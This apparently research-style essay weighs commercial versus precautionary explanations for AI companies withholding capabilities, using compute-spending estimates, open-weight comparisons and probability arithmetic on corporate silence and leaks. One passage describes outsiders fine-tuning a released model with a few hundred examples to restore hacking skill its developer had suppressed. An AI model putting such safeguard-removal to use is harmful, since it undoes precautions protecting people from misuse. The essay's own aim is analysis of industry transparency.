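An outsider can test whether a released model does much better when a customer pays for more computation. If it does, the ordinary product's weaknesses are partly due to how much computation its price covers. Comparing the public model with the company's internal one is most informative when both get the same computing budget and number of attempts. If the public model then catches up, the internal model's better results came from more spending rather than a better model. Any remaining gap must come from the model itself or the tools around it.

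Companies limit how much effort a customer can buy, so a result that stops improving may only reflect that limit. The test also can't show what different training would have added. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a customer who had paid for a hundred attempts by GPT-4o would probably not have discovered what o3 could do.

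Even a positive result doesn't show whether the high price is a commercial matter or a technical one, though waiting can help to distinguish them. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an investor's annual report on AI, says the inference cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, a result that costs 50 times too much becomes affordable in about a year and a half. If a company still isn't selling the ability long after that, cost is no longer a good explanation.

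### Developers with other incentives

Universities don't need to please subscribers, and companies that give away their model weights earn less from repeat use. If a feature is missing from commercial products only because it's unprofitable, one of these developers might build it anyway.

Open developers are close enough behind closed companies for the comparison to be useful. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general ability. In hacking, the delay is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimates that open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind. It would therefore be unusual for open developers to still lack a feature that closed companies had been selling for a year. If nobody offers a feature,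 as with continual learning, the most likely reason is that nobody can make it work yet.

A success by outsiders is much stronger evidence than a failure. It proves that what they tried is possible, but not that a company rejected it for the sake of profit. A failure may only mean that the outsiders lacked money. MiniMax, a Chinese company that publishes most of its models, spent $141 million on computing for research and development in a year, which is small by OpenAI's standards but far more than most universities can afford.

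Open developers are also less independent than they look. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A developer that trains on Claude's answers will tend to reproduce Claude's strengths and manner, whatever its own incentives are. MiniMax and its competitor Z.ai also have shareholders and customers. A university's model trained without any company's outputs would be a better comparison for questions about manner, such as whether flattery comes from the profit motive.

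### When the incentive changes and the technology does not

OpenAI removed ChatGPT's router for free users but kept it for most paying subscribers, which came close to a controlled experiment. A technical limit can't explain why only some users lost it. The two groups may want different things from ChatGPT, but the commercial explanation is itself about differences between customers.

Anthropic's publication of its loss curve is a similar case, but with information instead of a product. The measurements go back to the first Claude model in 2023, so Anthropic had had most of them for years, but it didn't publish them until 12 days after OpenAI published its own. Its earlier silence was therefore a choice, but an outsider can't tell from this whether the company was protecting a lead or saw no benefit in publishing alone.

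Clean cases like these are rare because incentives and technology usually change together. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably could have trained GPT-5 for longer but chose not to because of strong market pressure. But it also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it learned how to scale up post-training productively. Competition and an unsolved technical problem both contributed to the smaller run, and an outsider can't tell how much each mattered.

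### Getting more out of a released model

Outsiders can also try to improve a model they already have. In one test that PyTorchKR describes, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 solved 52.5% of 100 programming tasks with one set of tools and 65.5% after researchers changed the tools, context and feedback but not the weights. With only 100 tasks, the size of the gain is uncertain, but some of the model's ability had evidently gone unused.

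Training after pre-training can make a model more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. The scores come from tests run in different ways, so small differences mean little. Still, models with equally good pre-training can differ greatly in capability, so a company could have a much better model than the one it has released without having trained a better base model.

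Outsiders can train a released model to do something it doesn't currently do, and the amount of work this takes helps show whether the developer already had that ability. A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model much about computer security, so if they make it good at hacking, the skill was probably there already and the developer had suppressed it. That supports the precaution explanation. If equally little training makes a flattering model candid without damaging its other abilities, the developer could have sold a candid one. But if outsiders need months of expert work, they have probably added an ability that the developer didn't have.

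The developer may also have overlooked an improvement that outsiders found, since thousands of people try things with a popular model and some will have ideas its makers did not. The approach works best with open weights, because the companies that interest outsiders most decide what customers may change in their models, and outsiders cannot fine-tune a model that isn't available.

### Following the computing power

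A company's spending is harder to hide than its models. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing costs from press reports. According to documents OpenAI had shown investors, it would spend $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on running its models. OpenAI also had a $1 billion charge for research computing, which was the 2024 share of a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024 and $5 billion on all research and development, including training.

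Epoch AI then estimated what the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. All the final runs together came to about $500 million, or 10% of the research and development total.

The remaining $4.5 billion would have paid for about eleven more models like GPT-4.5, but the spending alone does not prove that OpenAI got useful results from it. The total is uncertain, because the documents dated from September and included projections for the rest of the year, and because Epoch AI had to guess the accounting period. If OpenAI was spreading the research charge over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall to 8%, so the remainder would be even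 larger.

Denain and Wu found a way to check whether a gap between a company's total research computing and its final training runs is suspicious. They looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, which publish most of their models and disclosed their research computing when they sold shares in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for only 22.6% of that computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, so a large gap also exists at companies that publish most of their models. The figures have wide margins of error, and without its video models MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to Z.ai's.

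Companies spend the money on small experiments, generating training data, testing ideas before a large run, and models they never release. Chips also sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so the bill overstates how much computation the experiments used. A company with a secret breakthrough could therefore have similar accounts to one without.

Some of the spending also goes to work that fails. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pre-training. If that is right, part of the unexplained billions paid for unsuccessful models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pre-training loss had then fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years.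 gw attributes this to OpenAI fixing its problems and applying two years of accumulated research at once, which Greg Brockman had described publicly that spring. On this account, OpenAI had useful findings that it wasn't yet selling, but it hadn't yet combined them into a finished model.

The sums have since grown much larger. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

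Anthropic seems to be using a smaller share of its computing to serve customers. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put its 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and imply about $2.7 billion for serving customers, or 40% of the combined total. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of an $8.9 billion bill in the first half of 2026. The two sources may define the categories differently. If the shift is real, Anthropic is doing more than building what it can sell this year, although investment in next year's products is commercial too.

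Heavy spending on experiments can also explain fast progress without any secret method. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Quadrupling the computing while labour stays the same would multiply the rate of progress by 4^0.45, or 1.87, which is close to the doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration, whereas METR's guess was 80%. But Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had reason to buy the extra computing because AI had made its researchers more productive, so the two causes are hard to separate.

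More detailed accounts of how companies use their computing would help. In September, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies publish how they allocate it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that in one week of July, safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing and research led by AI took about 12%. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job with its purpose, user and model, and publish the totals. They argue that with strict auditing, the error could be as low as about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

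An estimate with a 6% error would be accurate enough to show whether a company had moved most of its chips from customers to research, but not to rule out a hidden model. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that its largest models may have taken more. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rent for $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $210 million. Anthropic currently spends nearly $40 billion a year, so a 6% error is $2.4 billion, enough to train more than ten models of that size.

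### What silence shows

When no company sells a feature, outsiders often infer that none of them has it. The strength of this inference depends on how many companies would have to be keeping quiet for it to be wrong.

Suppose a company that could sell a certain feature would stay silent about it for a year with probability 0.4. If four companies could sell it and decided independently, the probability that all four stayed silent would be 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. A year of silence is therefore strong evidence against a secret that all four share, but weak evidence against a secret that only one holds.

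An outsider's conclusion also depends on what seemed likely beforehand. In this made-up example, the outsider starts out thinking that probably nobody has the feature:

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a year's silence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company has the feature | 60% | 100% | 87.6% |
| One company has it | 20% | 40% | 11.7% |
| All four have it | 20% | 2.6% | 0.7% |

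A secret shared between companies and a secret kept by one company seemed equally likely before the year of silence, but afterwards the single company's secret is about 16 times as likely.

The result depends heavily on the companies deciding independently. They might all keep quiet for the same reason, such as a danger they all recognise or a government request. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, while each company's overall probability of silence is still 0.4. The chance that all four stay silent then rises from 2.6% to about 20%, and the probability of a shared secret after a year rises from 0.7% to 5.6%. So silence is less informative about dangerous abilities than about harmless ones.

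Silence also takes time to become useful evidence. If companies are equally likely to break their silence in any month, three months of silence from four companies is no more surprising than a year of silence from one. An outsider can't infer much from silence about something a company may have achieved last month, and AI research now moves fast enough for this limit to matter.

The figure of 0.4 is invented, and the right one depends on the feature. The probability that a company stays silent should be lower for a model that learns on the job, because the company would give up a lot of money by waiting to sell it, and higher for a method that mainly helps the company's own research.

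### Whether a large advance could stay secret

Field and colleagues asked researchers what companies would do with models that can do AI research, a case in which silence would be likely. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, including three who thought it would depend on the company. These answers are more evenly split than those behind a separate finding, that 17 of all 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced models for themselves.

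The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a released model would help competitors. This came up in 12 interviews, slightly more often than the shortage of computing power and twice as often as worries about the technology spreading. The researchers' reasons therefore included commercial motives, cost and, to some extent, precaution. The most common argument for public release was that companies need revenue, but seven participants thought governments might intervene, and one predicted that "the FBI would raid them". Six pointed to differences in business model and culture, and four thought customers in other fields would find uses that an AI company could not.

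The interviews date from 2025, before companies had faced most of the decisions in the table above. The sample was small and not random, and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and professional contacts. Even with a random sample of 20, an estimate of "half" would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Only one researcher identified the reasons in the transcripts, and the AI model Claude sorted the participants into those expecting secrecy and those expecting release.

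Events since then have been closest to the mixed answers. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model capable of research, to the public but restricted its help with building advanced language models.

Three participants doubted that companies could keep an advantage secret, because employees change jobs, spies steal information and rivals make the same discoveries. Large computing projects are also visible. Epoch AI used satellite images of a data centre in Arizona to help estimate the cost of GPT-4.5, and it could estimate OpenAI's total stock of chips because OpenAI had disclosed its electric power capacity. But satellite images don't show whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or running thousands of research agents.

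The chance of keeping a secret falls quickly as more people know it. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month. The chance that nobody leaks it for a year is then 55% with 50 people (0.999⁶⁰⁰), but only 0.25% with 500. AI could make secrecy easier by replacing staff, since a company can monitor its agents constantly and erase what they remember. If a project that once needed 500 people needs only 50 and a large number of agents, a year of secrecy becomes slightly more likely than not. The project could also finish sooner, and even 500 people would have a 22% chance of keeping a secret for three months.

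These estimates assume that leaks are independent and that people would believe them. An employee who announced a breakthrough without evidence might sound like another person exaggerating what AI can do. Convincing outsiders would probably take internal documents or records of the model's work, and removing those is riskier than speaking out. A company might also fund continued private work by selling weaker models.

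So far, companies have been better at hiding the details of a project than its existence. Outsiders heard about Q*, Mythos Preview and dozens of xAI's internal models through leaks, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that much stronger models existed, but none of this revealed how the models worked. It is therefore unlikely that a company has had a world-changing system for years without a rumour of it. It is much more plausible that a company has kept secret a useful training method known to a few dozen people.

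### What would count against the commercial explanation

A critic could object that the commercial explanation fits any outcome. Someone who holds it can say that a company sells a model for revenue, withholds one to protect its lead, warns of danger for publicity, and stays silent to keep secrets. If the explanation could never be wrong, we could not use it to infer what companies have.

The objection is fair when somebody chooses the motive after the event. But such flexibility weakens the explanation, because a theory that allows for every outcome can't make any of them likely. Suppose the loose version of the commercial explanation gives release and withholding a 50% chance each, while the precaution explanation gives an 80% chance to what happens in each of three independent cases. The probability of the whole sequence is then 12.5% under the loose version and 51% under the precaution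 explanation, so the evidence favours precaution by about four to one. To do better, supporters of the commercial explanation have to say in advance which motive will be stronger. For example, they might predict that a company will release its model soon after a rival sells an equal one.

Three kinds of evidence would count against this version of the commercial explanation. The first is internal records showing that engineers had repeatedly tried to build a missing feature that managers wanted to sell. The second is companies with very different sources of income, including some with nothing to sell, repeatedly producing the same kind of model. The third is a customer who offered many times the usual price for something and could not get it, even though the company had no safety objection.

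Commercial incentives would also be a weaker explanation if a company gave its competitors useful information and got nothing in return. OpenAI's publication of its loss curve is a possible example. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who acknowledged that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety standards mattered more. However, the curve shows how much progress OpenAI has made, not the methods it used. OpenAI also received praise for publishing it, and got its main rival's figures soon afterwards. Publishing probably put OpenAI at a real but small disadvantage.

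The strongest evidence against the commercial explanation would be a finished model that a company kept off the market while customers left for an equal or better one. Anthropic's pause on releases may soon provide a test, because it has an internal model that scores well above anything it sells. If OpenAI starts selling an equally good model and Anthropic still waits for months, protecting a lead will no longer explain the delay. If Anthropic ends the pause within weeks of a rival's launch and its filters are no better than before, the commercial explanation will have correctly predicted something that might not have happened.
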